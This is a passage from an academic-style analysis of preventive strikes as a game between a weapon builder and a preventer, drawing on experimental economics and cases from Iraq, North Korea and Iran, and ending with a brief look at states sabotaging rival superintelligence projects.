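However, their paper *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* uses examples to question the usual case for safe (minimax) play in zero-sum games with several stages. Hart et al. (1994) list them among the critics of the standard argument for maximin strategies.

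In the build-or-prevent example, the challenge applies fully only to the preventer, which can guarantee its equilibrium payoff of −6 by striking for certain. The builder expects −4 in equilibrium but can guarantee only −5, by refraining. If both choose these safe actions, the result is always a mistaken strike, with payoffs of −5 for the builder and −6 for the preventer. If the bargaining surplus is split equally, this change lowers the payment to the builder from 1 to 0.5.

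More generally, if both sides play safe, the payment is (*c* − *d*)/2, which is *dk*/2*g* lower than in equilibrium. It no longer depends on the cost of building or the value of the weapon. Export controls that double *k*, the cost of building, would raise the payment to 1.5 in equilibrium but leave it at 0.5 if both sides play safe.

A preventer certain that the builder will refrain should hold, and get 0 instead of −6. The builder would then want to build, and the cycle would start again. Safe play is therefore not stable between two sides that can predict each other. Only the preventer has reason to depart from it, since refraining is the builder's best reply to a certain strike. But a preventer that distrusts its own predictions may still strike. If its best estimate of the chance of building is 10 per cent, its expected payoff is −2 from holding and −6 from striking, so by striking it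 gives up 4 on average in return for a guaranteed payoff.

That guarantee also depends on strikes never failing. If they fail one time in ten, striking with certainty guarantees the preventer only −8, while the equilibrium gives it −6.67. The preventer then has to accept a worse expected payoff for safety, as the builder already did.

Ismail shows another weakness of the maximin rule by giving each player in the game above a third option, called "trick". A player who chooses it always gets 0, and the other gets slightly less than 0 unless they choose it too. The old equilibrium survives, and a player expecting 3 or 4 has no reason to switch to "trick". But "trick" is now the maximin strategy, so a player following this worst-case rule can give up a good deal to guard against a move that the opponent has no reason to make. If both players follow the rule, they each get 0.

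In *Maximin vs Nash*, a forum post about work with Shaun Hargreaves Heap, Seven (2026) asks when safe play gives better actual results than any equilibrium. In the post's three-by-three example, each player expects 5.75 in the only equilibrium, and the payoffs imply that each would expect about 6.1 if both played safe. In the build-or-prevent game, safe play by both sides leaves the preventer with the same −6 as in equilibrium and makes the builder worse off whenever building costs something.

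### A confrontation that happens only once

The payment stays at 1 if both sides expect the equilibrium odds during the talks, whether those odds come from deliberate randomizing, hidden variations in payoffs, beliefs, or the habits of strangers. Safe play changes the payment, as do known habits and beliefs that differ from the equilibrium.

Deliberate randomizing is the least convincing explanation of a mixed strategy when two governments will meet only once. A cabinet would have to draw lots on whether to go to war, then obey the result, though it expected no gain from doing so. Observers could not infer the cabinet's odds from a single decision.

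Harsanyi's account fits better, since each government can have definite reasons for what it does, and the odds describe only its rival's uncertainty about its costs. The rival still has to know roughly how much those hidden costs might vary, which is plausible between old adversaries but much less so when a new leader has just taken power.

The belief interpretation does not require the game to be repeated, but each government must know what the other expects. Negotiators could try to establish this during the talks, although a builder that wants a higher payment has an incentive to claim it does not fear a strike. Population frequencies help little unless many earlier disputes had similar payoffs and both sides know what happened in them.

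A government that can learn almost nothing about its rival may well prefer to play safe, because the payoff that safe play guarantees does not depend on what the rival thinks. In the example, safe play changes the treaty payment by only 0.5, and both sides still gain from a deal. Mutual optimism is a bigger obstacle because it can leave no payment that both would accept.

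## What laboratory experiments show

Experimenters have mostly tested the parts of this theory separately, in games with only a mixed equilibrium, in inspection games, and in games where people arm or bargain under the threat of attack. Groups of volunteers spread their choices over both options, much as the theory predicts. But people also respond to their own payoffs, which should affect only the other player's probabilities in the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game.

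### People respond to their own rewards

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, report on games that people played only once, as governments in a crisis might. One is matching pennies, in which the first player wants the two choices to match and the second wants them to differ. These are the payoffs in cents, the first player's first:

| | Left | Right |
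|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Like the build-or-prevent game, this one has a best-reply cycle and no pure-strategy equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player chooses each option half the time, and the subjects came very close to that.

Goeree and Holt then changed one number, the first player's reward for Top when the second player chooses Left. The second player's payoffs did not change, so the first player should still have chosen Top half the time.

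| First player's reward for Top and Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Almost everyone chose Top when it could pay $3.20, and hardly anyone did when it could pay at most 44 cents. This is an own-payoff effect, in which people choose an action more often when their own payoff from it rises.

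The second players did roughly what the theory predicts. They seem to have realized that a reward of $3.20 would tempt their opponents, and most avoided Left. Enough still chose Left that the first players were right to choose Top, which was worth about 85 cents on average, compared with 74 for Bottom.

Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) both found that the size of subjects' own possible payoffs influenced their choices, even when they played the same game many times.

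However, the results depend on how subjects are matched with opponents. In *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, Friedman and Zhao (2021) used two games in which the equilibrium and the maximin strategy, the safe choice discussed earlier, assign different probabilities to the actions. In some sessions each subject faced one randomly chosen opponent at a time, and in others each was paid according to the average choice of the whole population. The equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well when subjects played against the average, and it did better than maximin in every version. Playing against an average removes most of the luck from each result, so subjects can see more easily which action earns more, but a government facing one rival in one crisis doesn't get this clearer feedback.

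### A model of noisy choice

Researchers usually fit such results with quantal response equilibrium, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and that a mistake is less likely the more it would reduce the player's payoff. Each player also expects the other to make mistakes and responds to how likely the other is to choose each action.

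In the most common version of quantal response equilibrium, the odds in favour of one action over another are *e*<sup>λ*D*</sup> to 1, where *D* is how much more the first action pays on average and λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. If λ is 0, they choose every action with equal probability. As λ grows without limit, their choices approach a Nash equilibrium.

For the build-or-prevent game this gives two equations, which replace the indifference conditions:

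- ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = λ[(1 − *s*)*g* − *k*]
- ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = λ(*pL* − *c*)

The builder's own payoffs now affect its probability of building. When *g*, the value of the weapon, rises, the preventer strikes more often, as in the ordinary equilibrium, but only if building has also become more common. The next table gives the solutions for the usual numbers (*k* = 2, *d* = 5, *L* = 20 and *c* = 6) when *g* rises from 10 to 20. Its last column shows the payment for restraint under an equal split, assuming the two sides foresee how they would behave after a breakdown.

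| Precision λ | Builds | Strikes | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 2.07 → 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 1.12 → 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.74 |
| No mistakes | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.75 |

The builder builds more often in every row that allows for mistakes, but the payment rises only when the players are very imprecise. At λ = 0.2, players choose an action only about 1.2 times as often as an alternative whose payoff is 1 lower, compared with 2.7 times as often at λ = 1.

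Quantal response equilibrium has a free parameter, which makes it easier to fit to data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The model does rule out some patterns, however. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* tests it on the kind of game that Aumann and Maschler used to challenge equilibrium play, and lets subjects set their own probabilities for the two actions. Their choices were far from both the Nash equilibrium and the safe strategies, but quantal response equilibrium predicted the averages well. People who can guarantee themselves the Nash equilibrium payoff therefore do not necessarily choose the safe strategy.

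### What eagerness would do to a deal

A simpler example with invented probabilities shows why the payment can move either way. If doubling *g* to 20 raises the chance of building from 0.3 to 0.4, and the preventer still strikes with probability 0.8, the expected payoffs when bargaining breaks down are −3.2 for the builder and −6.4 for the preventer. The payment under an equal split then rises from 1 to 1.6, whereas in equilibrium it would fall to 0.75.

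Half of this increase, 0.3, comes from the own-payoff effect, which leads the builder to build more often. The other half arises because a weapon that survives is now worth twice as much to the builder. That change alone would raise the payment to 1.3 if the builder still built with probability 0.3 and the preventer did not react.

The preventer's reaction therefore matters at least as much as the builder's eagerness to build. If the strike rate rises to 0.9, as it should, and the building rate rises to 0.4, the payment falls to 0.85. At that strike rate, the payment would exceed 1 only if the building rate were above 0.55.

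The second players in Goeree and Holt's experiment responded to the first players' temptation by shifting their choices most of the way to the equilibrium odds. If governments are as good at anticipating a rival's temptation, a builder that wants the weapon more should still get a little less for giving it up. But the players' task was easy because they could see exactly how large the temptation was.

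### Penalties and inspections

Of the games studied in the laboratory, inspection games are the closest match to the build-or-prevent game. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experiment to test Tsebelis's claim that heavier penalties reduce inspections and leave crime unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) analyses the experiment's results in detail.

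The experiment involved 196 people at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so that they had property to lose. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 periods. In each period the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check on one of the potential thieves and earned 10 points for catching a theft.

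The penalty for being caught stealing was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of experience. In equilibrium, half of the potential thieves should steal at either penalty, because inspectors break even on checking at that rate. Inspectors should check 83 per cent of the time when the penalty is low and 20 per cent when it is high.

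The heavier penalty reduced both theft and inspection, with a stronger effect on theft. People stole more than half the time under the low penalty and less than half the time under the high one. Inspection fell less than predicted, because inspectors checked too rarely when the penalty was low and too often when it was high.

The same people probably stole less when the penalty rose because each side responded sensibly, though imprecisely, to what the other was doing. Inspections were common enough under the high penalty that stealing lost money on average, and rare enough under the low penalty that it made money. Some subjects may have disliked stealing from a person who had earned the money, which could change the general level of theft but would not easily explain why it fell when the penalty rose.

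Quantal response equilibrium predicts the whole pattern. With λ = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, it predicts that a higher penalty reduces theft from 59 to 28 per cent and inspections from 54 to 39 per cent. Rauhut and Junker instead simulated agents who made random errors either in learning about the others or in choosing an action. They concluded that people make both kinds of error and that punishment deters because of these errors.

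These results support Tsebelis's critics, at least for inexperienced people. They also matter for predicting the effect of extra damage that falls only on a builder caught building. In equilibrium, adding 10 units of this damage halves the probability of a strike to 0.4 and raises the payment for restraint to 2. If both sides instead reacted as the Leipzig subjects did, the probability of a strike might fall only to 0.6 and the probability of building to 0.2 (both numbers are invented for illustration). The builder would then expect −3.8 from a breakdown in bargaining and the preventer −5.2, so the payment would fall to 0.7. In that case, being able to spare an innocent builder would get the preventer better terms, whereas in equilibrium it leads to worse ones.

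In another inspection experiment, *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen, 2014) compared fines for people caught breaking a rule with bonuses for people found obeying it. The inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus, so theory predicts that fines will reduce violations by making it more profitable to catch someone, and that bonuses will increase violations by making inspections more expensive. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

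A fall in violations after a fine is therefore evidence against the equilibrium when the inspector's reward stays the same, as it did in Leipzig, but may not be when the fine also raises that reward. Likewise, if a preventer seizes assets from a builder it catches, a fall in building may not be evidence against the equilibrium, because the seizure makes striking more attractive as well as punishing the builder.

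### Striking out of fear

Experiments on first strikes suggest that people attack out of fear as well as for material gain. In a game by Abbink and de Haan (2014), either of two players can strike the other in any round. The victim loses nearly everything and cannot strike back, but the attacker gains no money. Players who cared only about money would never attack, yet up to 80 per cent of subjects did.

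Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned money from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets ruined the other, wiping out its past earnings and 90 per cent of its future ones. If the two had the same number, a strike ruined both. A player who struck with fewer rockets ruined only itself.

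The equilibrium is peaceful and involves no mixing. Nobody gains by striking in the last round, so nobody needs rockets then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the experiment, however, players who could see each other's rockets spent an average of AU$7.22 on them, and 13 of the 29 pairs ended in a strike. One player gained an advantage in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the stronger player struck at once.

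Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer. Only 3 of 29 pairs had a strike, and each ruined both players. One of the three attackers said afterwards that it had been a mistake. Average spending on rockets was about the same as before.

In a build-or-prevent game, by contrast, hidden building gives the preventer a reason to strike, and the strike always stops the weapon. An attacker in the rocket game is ruined if the victim turns out to be at least as well armed, so secrecy protected the Monash students in the same way that ambiguity protects the small country in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The experiment does not show that secrecy would protect a builder whose weapon is unfinished and cannot be used to strike back.

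A third version gave one player half a rocket at the start, so the two could never be equal. Strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. In nine of these, the favoured player struck in the first round, which comes closest to preventive war because it removes any chance that the weaker player will catch up. In eight others, the favoured player waited before striking, and in five of those eight the weaker player had already bought at least one rocket. In the remaining four of the 21, the weaker player overtook the favoured one and attacked.

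Peace was more common when the gap in rockets between the two players was larger. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. Fearon's model gives the opposite result, since a small lead rarely causes war and a large one nearly always does. States in his model gain from conquest, so a state that can win will attack. Striking in the experiment only costs money, so a player far enough ahead to feel safe has no reason to do it.

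This suggests that holding harms a preventer by more than the expected loss from a weapon. If fear adds to *L*, then in the equilibrium of the build-or-prevent game the builder builds less often and the preventer strikes just as often. The experiments suggest that frightened people would probably also strike more often, which would lower both the builder's breakdown payoff and its payment for restraint. None of the experiments tests this directly.

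### Whether offers follow breakdown payoffs

In the last version of the rocket game, the two players could also divide AU$7 in each round until one of them struck. Each moved a cursor to show how much they wanted and could see the other's demand change. If the demands were compatible after 60 seconds, both players got what they had asked for. Otherwise, each received only their own lottery winnings for that round, which ranged from AU$1.70 to AU$3.40.

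This made peace much more valuable, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent. In the 19 peaceful pairs, bargaining failed only four times out of 228.

The terms did not follow Nash's theory. If both sides know the breakdown payoffs and split the surplus equally, a player whose lottery winnings rise by AU$1 should get 50 cents more. Abbink and colleagues found that lottery winnings had almost no effect on demands. In 89 per cent of cases both players asked for AU$3.50, half of the total. Each additional rocket a player held raised their demand by about 3 cents, an effect too weak to distinguish clearly from chance.

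The design may explain part of this. Only the player who won a lottery knew the amount, so a claim to deserve more would have been hard to believe. Half of the AU$7 was more than anyone could win in the lottery, so both players always did better with an equal division than with a breakdown. This made equal division an obvious compromise in every round, and neither player had to work out what the other would accept.

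In *Balance of Power and the Propensity of Conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) had people bargain when one side was more likely to win a fight. The results of bargaining reflected the players' unequal strength. Greater inequality in strength made conflict more likely when the players made their own demands, but it did not affect the likelihood of conflict when a proposal came from outside.

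Together, the two experiments suggest that people adjust their demands to a difference in strength when both can see it, and otherwise tend to divide things equally. Unequal strength also makes it harder for each side to guess what the other will demand, a problem that the equilibrium theory of earlier deals leaves out.

In the build-or-prevent example, the closest equivalent to an equal division is a treaty in which the builder refrains, the preventer holds, and nobody pays. Both sides prefer this treaty to a breakdown, and two negotiators might well settle on it without calculating a payment of 1. They could keep the same terms if *g* or *k* changed.

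With *c* = 25, however, the preventer would never strike, and the builder would expect 8 if the talks broke down. The builder would therefore prefer building to a treaty without payment. If the preventer insisted on such a treaty as the fair solution, the talks would fail, although both sides would gain from a treaty with any payment between 8 and 20.

Neither bargaining experiment required subjects to forecast a breakdown payoff from how both sides would mix, which is the hardest step in this theory. Abbink and colleagues' subjects knew their own lottery winnings before they bargained. Negotiators who talk before a hidden choice have to predict how often the builder would build and the preventer would strike. A pair that expects an own-payoff effect may agree on different terms from an equally rational pair that expects equilibrium play, even if both pairs would behave identically after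 a breakdown.

### Practice and larger stakes

Professional athletes have far more practice and much more to gain than student volunteers. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, examined tennis serves, which a player can aim to either side of the receiver. If both players mix correctly, the server should win equally often on either side, and the win rates were consistent with this. But servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, studied more than 1,400 football penalties and found equal success rates and no predictable pattern in the order of choices.

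*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) uses data on nearly half a million tennis serves. Win rates matched the theory very closely for men and somewhat less closely for women, and higher-ranked players matched it more closely than lower-ranked ones. Practice therefore seems to help, although better players may also differ in talent.

These studies test whether two actions are equally successful when experts choose them. They provide less evidence about what happens when a reward suddenly changes, which is when the own-payoff effect appears. A tennis player also learns from thousands of serves whether an action is working. No cabinet has had comparable practice at preventive war, so in this respect its members may be more like Goeree and Holt's first-time players than like professionals.

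Cabinets have more at stake than the Monash students, who earned an average of AU$31.50 for about an hour. In quantal response equilibrium, multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying λ by five. If people facing larger stakes kept the same λ, a pair that behaved as in the first row of the earlier table in a small game would behave as in the third row in a large one. Doubling the value of the weapon would then lower the payment for restraint instead of raising it. But fear, haste and poor information could make choices in a crisis less precise, and experiments with small sums cannot show whether this would outweigh the effect of larger stakes.

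## Nuclear programmes, AI projects and the limits of case evidence

Governments that consider bombing a nuclear programme face far larger stakes than any laboratory experiment can offer, but such decisions are rare and differ from one another in many ways at once.

### How often states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted such facilities or materials, and he calls attacks relatively rare.

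Most attacks came during wars that had already begun, when a government has little more to lose by bombing one more target. They are therefore weaker evidence about the choice a preventer faces in peacetime. According to an article on the political science website Good Authority, only two strikes between 1941 and the article's publication came in peacetime: Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The attack on Iran in June 2025 is arguably a third, although Israel and Iran had already fired on each other directly in 2024.

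Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a state is more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme when it feels highly threatened by that country getting the bomb. The threat is greater if the two have had a violent conflict before, if the country building the bomb is very autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests are opposed. The estimate for earlier violent conflict is nearly three times its standard error, and Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code. Rerunning the code checks the arithmetic but not whether the analysis left out some other cause. Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

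The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. A dataset described in Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and shows a rising trend. Assassinations are the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyber weapons and, more recently, drones. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* reports that at least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national programmes, but this includes capturing or threatening them as well as killing them. The count should exclude uses of force near nuclear sites that weren't attempts to stop a country from building a bomb, such as Russia's occupation of Ukrainian nuclear facilities, the starting point of RUSI's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*.

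Preventers nearly always hold back if we count only peacetime air strikes, but they act fairly often if we include killings and sabotage. The wider count suits the version of the game in which the preventer chooses the scale of its attack, so the result from the strict two-by-two game is a doubtful guide to the full record.

### Why a strike rate is hard to interpret

A single attack rules out a strike probability of zero but very little else. If a historian found three strikes in 12 comparable disputes, the strike rate would be 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 57 per cent.

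Even a large sample of disputes would not show whether preventers randomise. About a quarter of disputes would end in a strike if every preventer struck with probability 0.25, but also if a quarter of preventers always struck and the others never did. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to watch the same government face the same payoffs many times.

Dividing the number of strikes by the number of times governments considered striking doesn't solve the problem. An indifferent preventer should consider striking every time, but many governments that consider a strike are not indifferent, because they find that its consequences would be too severe.

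Benson and Wen describe one example, the American debate in the early 1960s about China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy at first called a Chinese bomb "intolerable". Later assessments described it as a setback the United States could live with, because China was militarily so much weaker. But a strike remained risky. The bombers would have had to fly deep into China, analysts did not know where all the sites were, and China might have retaliated against American allies. The United States tried to reduce the risks by proposing joint action to the Soviet Union, which declined. It also considered carrying Nationalist troops from Taiwan to the sites, but decided that it could not hide its role.

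In the two-by-two game, the estimate of *L* fell below *c*, so the preventer held with certainty. Officials may also have lowered their estimate of the harm, *L*, because a strike looked so difficult, in which case the estimates of *L* and *c* were not independent. The case belongs in a list of strikes considered, but the decision to hold did not come from a random draw.

A more promising test is to compare how often states strike and build in disputes with different payoffs. If both sides play mixed strategies, a weapon that is more dangerous to the preventer should make building rarer and leave the strike rate unchanged. A weapon that is worth more to the builder should make strikes more common.

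Fuhrmann and Kreps's main result is that attacks are more common when the threat to the preventer is greater, which seems to count against this. Volunteers in the experiments also responded to their own payoffs. But threat and attacks could be linked in this way even if every government played the equilibrium. Suppose that *c* = 6 and that *L* is 4 in half of all disputes and 20 in the other half. In the first half the preventer never strikes, because the weapon would hurt it less than an attack. In the second half it strikes 80 per cent of the time. Threat would then strongly predict strikes in the pooled data, although raising *L* from 20 to 40 would not change the strike rate. A fair test would use only disputes in which the weapon would clearly have hurt the preventer more than a strike, and there are probably too few of those.

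The share of strikes that are mistaken provides another test of the model. A preventer with no intelligence should strike equally often whether or not the other side has built, so 70 per cent of strikes in the original example would be mistaken. Both of Israel's early peacetime raids hit reactors that existed, which suggests that Israel had useful information and was responding to an alarm rather than striking blindly. However, a reactor does not prove that its owner has decided to make a bomb.

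### Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq is the obvious candidate for a mistaken strike, because Iraq turned out to have no active programme for weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro built their model of imperfect intelligence with this war in mind. They argue that the United States attacked without conclusive evidence because it could not be sure whether Iraq had a programme, and feared that a hidden one would shift the balance of power before anyone could react. In their view, Saddam Hussein could not easily have prevented the attack, since it is hard to prove that a programme does not exist.

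David Lake, a political scientist who had published his own bargaining account of the war, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of the analysis, including its explanation of how the attacks of September 2001 affected the timing of the war. But he questioned whether there was any uncertainty, saying that everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons.

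In the two-by-two example, the preventer is indifferent only if it puts the chance of a weapon at exactly 30 per cent. If it puts the chance near 100 per cent, its only best reply is to strike. If Lake is right, the American government was not indifferent, and its decision can be explained without a mixed strategy.

His point is also a problem for the model of imperfect intelligence. That model has no false alarms, so a preventer that is certain is also correct, but the administration was certain and wrong. A model with false alarms, such as the one by Jelnov and colleagues, can produce mistaken attacks after an alarming report, but its players know how often their reports are wrong, so they would rarely be as certain as the administration was. One reader of Lake's reply objected that starting from the administration's belief takes the least rational step for granted. Lake largely accepts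 this, and says that bargaining theory cannot explain why the administration held a belief that the Clinton administration had not shared.

The payoffs also may not have formed a cycle, which requires that the United States would have preferred not to strike if it knew Iraq had no programme. Lake notes that the administration defined success purely as removing Saddam from power. If it wanted him gone whether or not he had weapons, striking was its best choice either way, and proving that he had disarmed would not have helped him.

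Miscalculated costs could have had the same result. Lake thinks the administration badly underestimated the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion, possibly on purpose, because a realistic figure would have reduced public support. In the example, a government that believes a strike costs 6 may attack even though the strike really costs 25 and the weapon would cost it only 20.

Elizabeth Saunders, who studies how leaders' beliefs affect intervention, made a related argument in a comment on the post. She said that George W. Bush did not plan for nation-building because he disdained it, and that a president who thought it essential would have considered its cost and might have stayed out. On this view, *c* depends on who holds office, which makes it hard for a rival to know or a historian to measure.

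Saddam's conduct is also puzzling, because he obscured his intentions and actions throughout the 1990s and was still doing so when inspectors returned late in 2002, although by Lake's account war was by then almost certain. Lake argues that Saddam was also addressing Iran and Iraq's Shiite majority, and hoped that doubts about his weapons would deter them. A game with one preventer leaves these audiences out. Lake concedes that Debs and Monteiro's model works without them, but thinks that omitting them misses a central part of what went wrong.

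Simple misperception may explain as much, and it is compatible with the first explanation. If Saddam did not expect an invasion, as the evidence cited by Jelnov and colleagues suggests, he had little reason to humiliate himself to prevent one.

### North Korea in 1993 and 1994

The International Atomic Energy Agency found inconsistencies in what North Korea had declared and demanded special inspections in 1993. North Korea responded by threatening to leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. President Clinton seriously considered air strikes on the reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States planned for a strike before paying for a deal with North Korea.

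Officials estimated that the resulting war would leave 52,000 American troops and 490,000 South Korean troops dead or wounded, kill enormous numbers of North Koreans and civilians, and cost $61 billion. Clinton chose to negotiate instead. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its weapons programme and admitted inspectors. In return, according to Benson and Wen, the United States promised two light-water reactors, oil shipments, better diplomatic relations and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against the North.

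North Korea had hidden only part of its nuclear activity. Its reactor was visible, but inspectors could not establish how much plutonium the country had already extracted from the reactor's fuel. The United States could therefore see that North Korea had the means to make a bomb, but did not know whether it had made one.

The casualty estimates suggest there may have been no cycle. If a strike would have done the United States and its ally more harm than a North Korean bomb, the United States' best choice was not to attack, whether or not North Korea built one. In that case the theory predicts generous terms, because the concessions needed to secure the builder's restraint jump once the preventer would never attack.

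Benson and Wen instead interpret the case as an example of their mixed equilibrium, in which the preventer sometimes attacks and otherwise pays. Clinton's serious interest in a strike gives this interpretation some support. But a government with a one-in-four chance of attacking and a government that was never going to attack would both have signed the agreement, so the agreement doesn't show which kind Clinton's was. The decision may also have depended on chance. Jimmy Carter, the former president, visited Pyongyang in June 1994 and obtained a promise of a freeze while Clinton's advisers were still discussing military reinforcements. Nobody can say with much confidence what they would have done if he had not gone.

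The bargaining also took much longer than in the model, where one payment secures verified disarmament. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 in exchange for a Soviet promise of a nuclear power plant and closer economic cooperation, but it resisted inspections. The United States then offered to withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, suspended the annual Team Spirit military exercise in 1992, and agreed to a diplomatic meeting in New York. The Agreed Framework followed and collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear device.

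No outside power could enforce these bargains, so they look more like the self-enforcing deals discussed earlier than like a single binding sale.

Domestic politics offers another explanation. Scholars whom Benson and Wen cite point out that North Korea may have had less need of a nuclear deterrent than Taiwan or South Korea, both of which gave up their programmes. Leaders who need to survive at home may want a bomb, or the aid that other governments will give to stop one, for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. This explanation is broadly compatible with the game, since it only changes what *g* stands for. Others have asked whether Kim Jong-il was irrational. In September 2005 his government agreed to give up its whole programme and the next day made this conditional on two new reactors. The reversal could be a sign of instability, but a rational government that regretted the terms it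 had accepted would also behave this way.

### Iran in 2025 and afterwards

The attack on Iran in June 2025 came during negotiations. American and Iranian officials had met five times since April and planned to meet again on 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The one-round model doesn't allow for this, because in it force comes only after talks have failed. The model with offers and counteroffers fits better, because it lets the two sides fight between offers.

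Even that model omits the crucial fact that Israel was not part of the negotiations, so a deal between Washington and Tehran would not have bound it. Suppose that a second preventer would still strike with probability 0.4 after the builder had signed with the first. With *d* = 5, the builder would expect to lose 2 under the deal. If nothing else changed, the lowest payment it would accept would rise from −4 with one preventer to −2 with two, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 10 to 8. A builder therefore has good reason to ask for more if it doubts that its treaty partner can restrain an ally.

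Before the attack, Iran's activities were less hidden than in the model, because inspectors were still measuring its enriched uranium. They could not see whether its leaders had decided to make a weapon, but in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that they had not. If that was right, the attack was aimed at Iran's ability to build a bomb soon rather than at a bomb already under construction. "Build" and "refrain" describe this poorly, because Iran could move gradually closer to a weapon without committing to build one.

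The war made the dispute much more like the model, because inspectors can no longer locate the highly enriched uranium. The bombing helped create this uncertainty, which makes further strikes tempting.

It may also have ended the cycle, if there was one. A country that already has the uranium and the expertise would need to spend little more to build a weapon. If *k* has fallen from 2 to 0.5 in the example, the rate of failed attacks above which building is worthwhile, even when an attack is certain, drops from 20 to 5 per cent.

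Opinions differ on how well strikes work. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from an Israeli research institute, describes attacks that "incapacitate" weapons programmes in all three countries. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on the broader record, warns that strikes may halt a programme only temporarily, can drive it underground, and can give the attacker a false sense of security. The missing uranium makes the second view more convincing for Iran, at least so far. Iran is not necessarily building a weapon, though, since it may fear another attack or may not have decided.

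The timing of Israel's strike on Iran is hard to reconcile with a mixed strategy. In 2007 Whitney Raas and Austin Long judged that an Israeli attack on Iran would be no riskier than the 1981 raid on Iraq. Ephraim Sneh, a former Israeli deputy defence minister, argued in 2010 that a strike would set Iran back by years and that retaliation would be "painful, but bearable". Benson and Wen quote both as evidence that the conditions for a strike were close to being met, but Israel did not strike until 2025.

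A government that struck with a probability of about one in fifteen each year could produce such a wait. So could one that was certain to hold off until conditions changed. In 2024 Israel greatly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate, and damaged Iran's air defences. Both changes lowered the cost of a strike, *c*. In the mixed equilibrium, this should have made Iran build less often and left Israel's probability of attacking unchanged. Israel attacked soon after the cost fell, as one would expect if it simply responded to its own payoffs, but a single case can't settle the matter.

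Israeli politics may also have influenced the date. The governing coalition survived a vote to dissolve parliament the day before the attack. But an operation on that scale takes months to prepare, so the vote can explain very little about the decision to attack.

### Sabotage of rival AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states would sabotage a rival racing alone to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important fields. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps: China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, China attacks, and the United States backs down. He puts their probabilities at roughly 70, 60 and 60 per cent, or about 25 per cent for all three. The predicted result is deterrence in pure strategies, which requires states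 to observe the projects they want to deter.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy.

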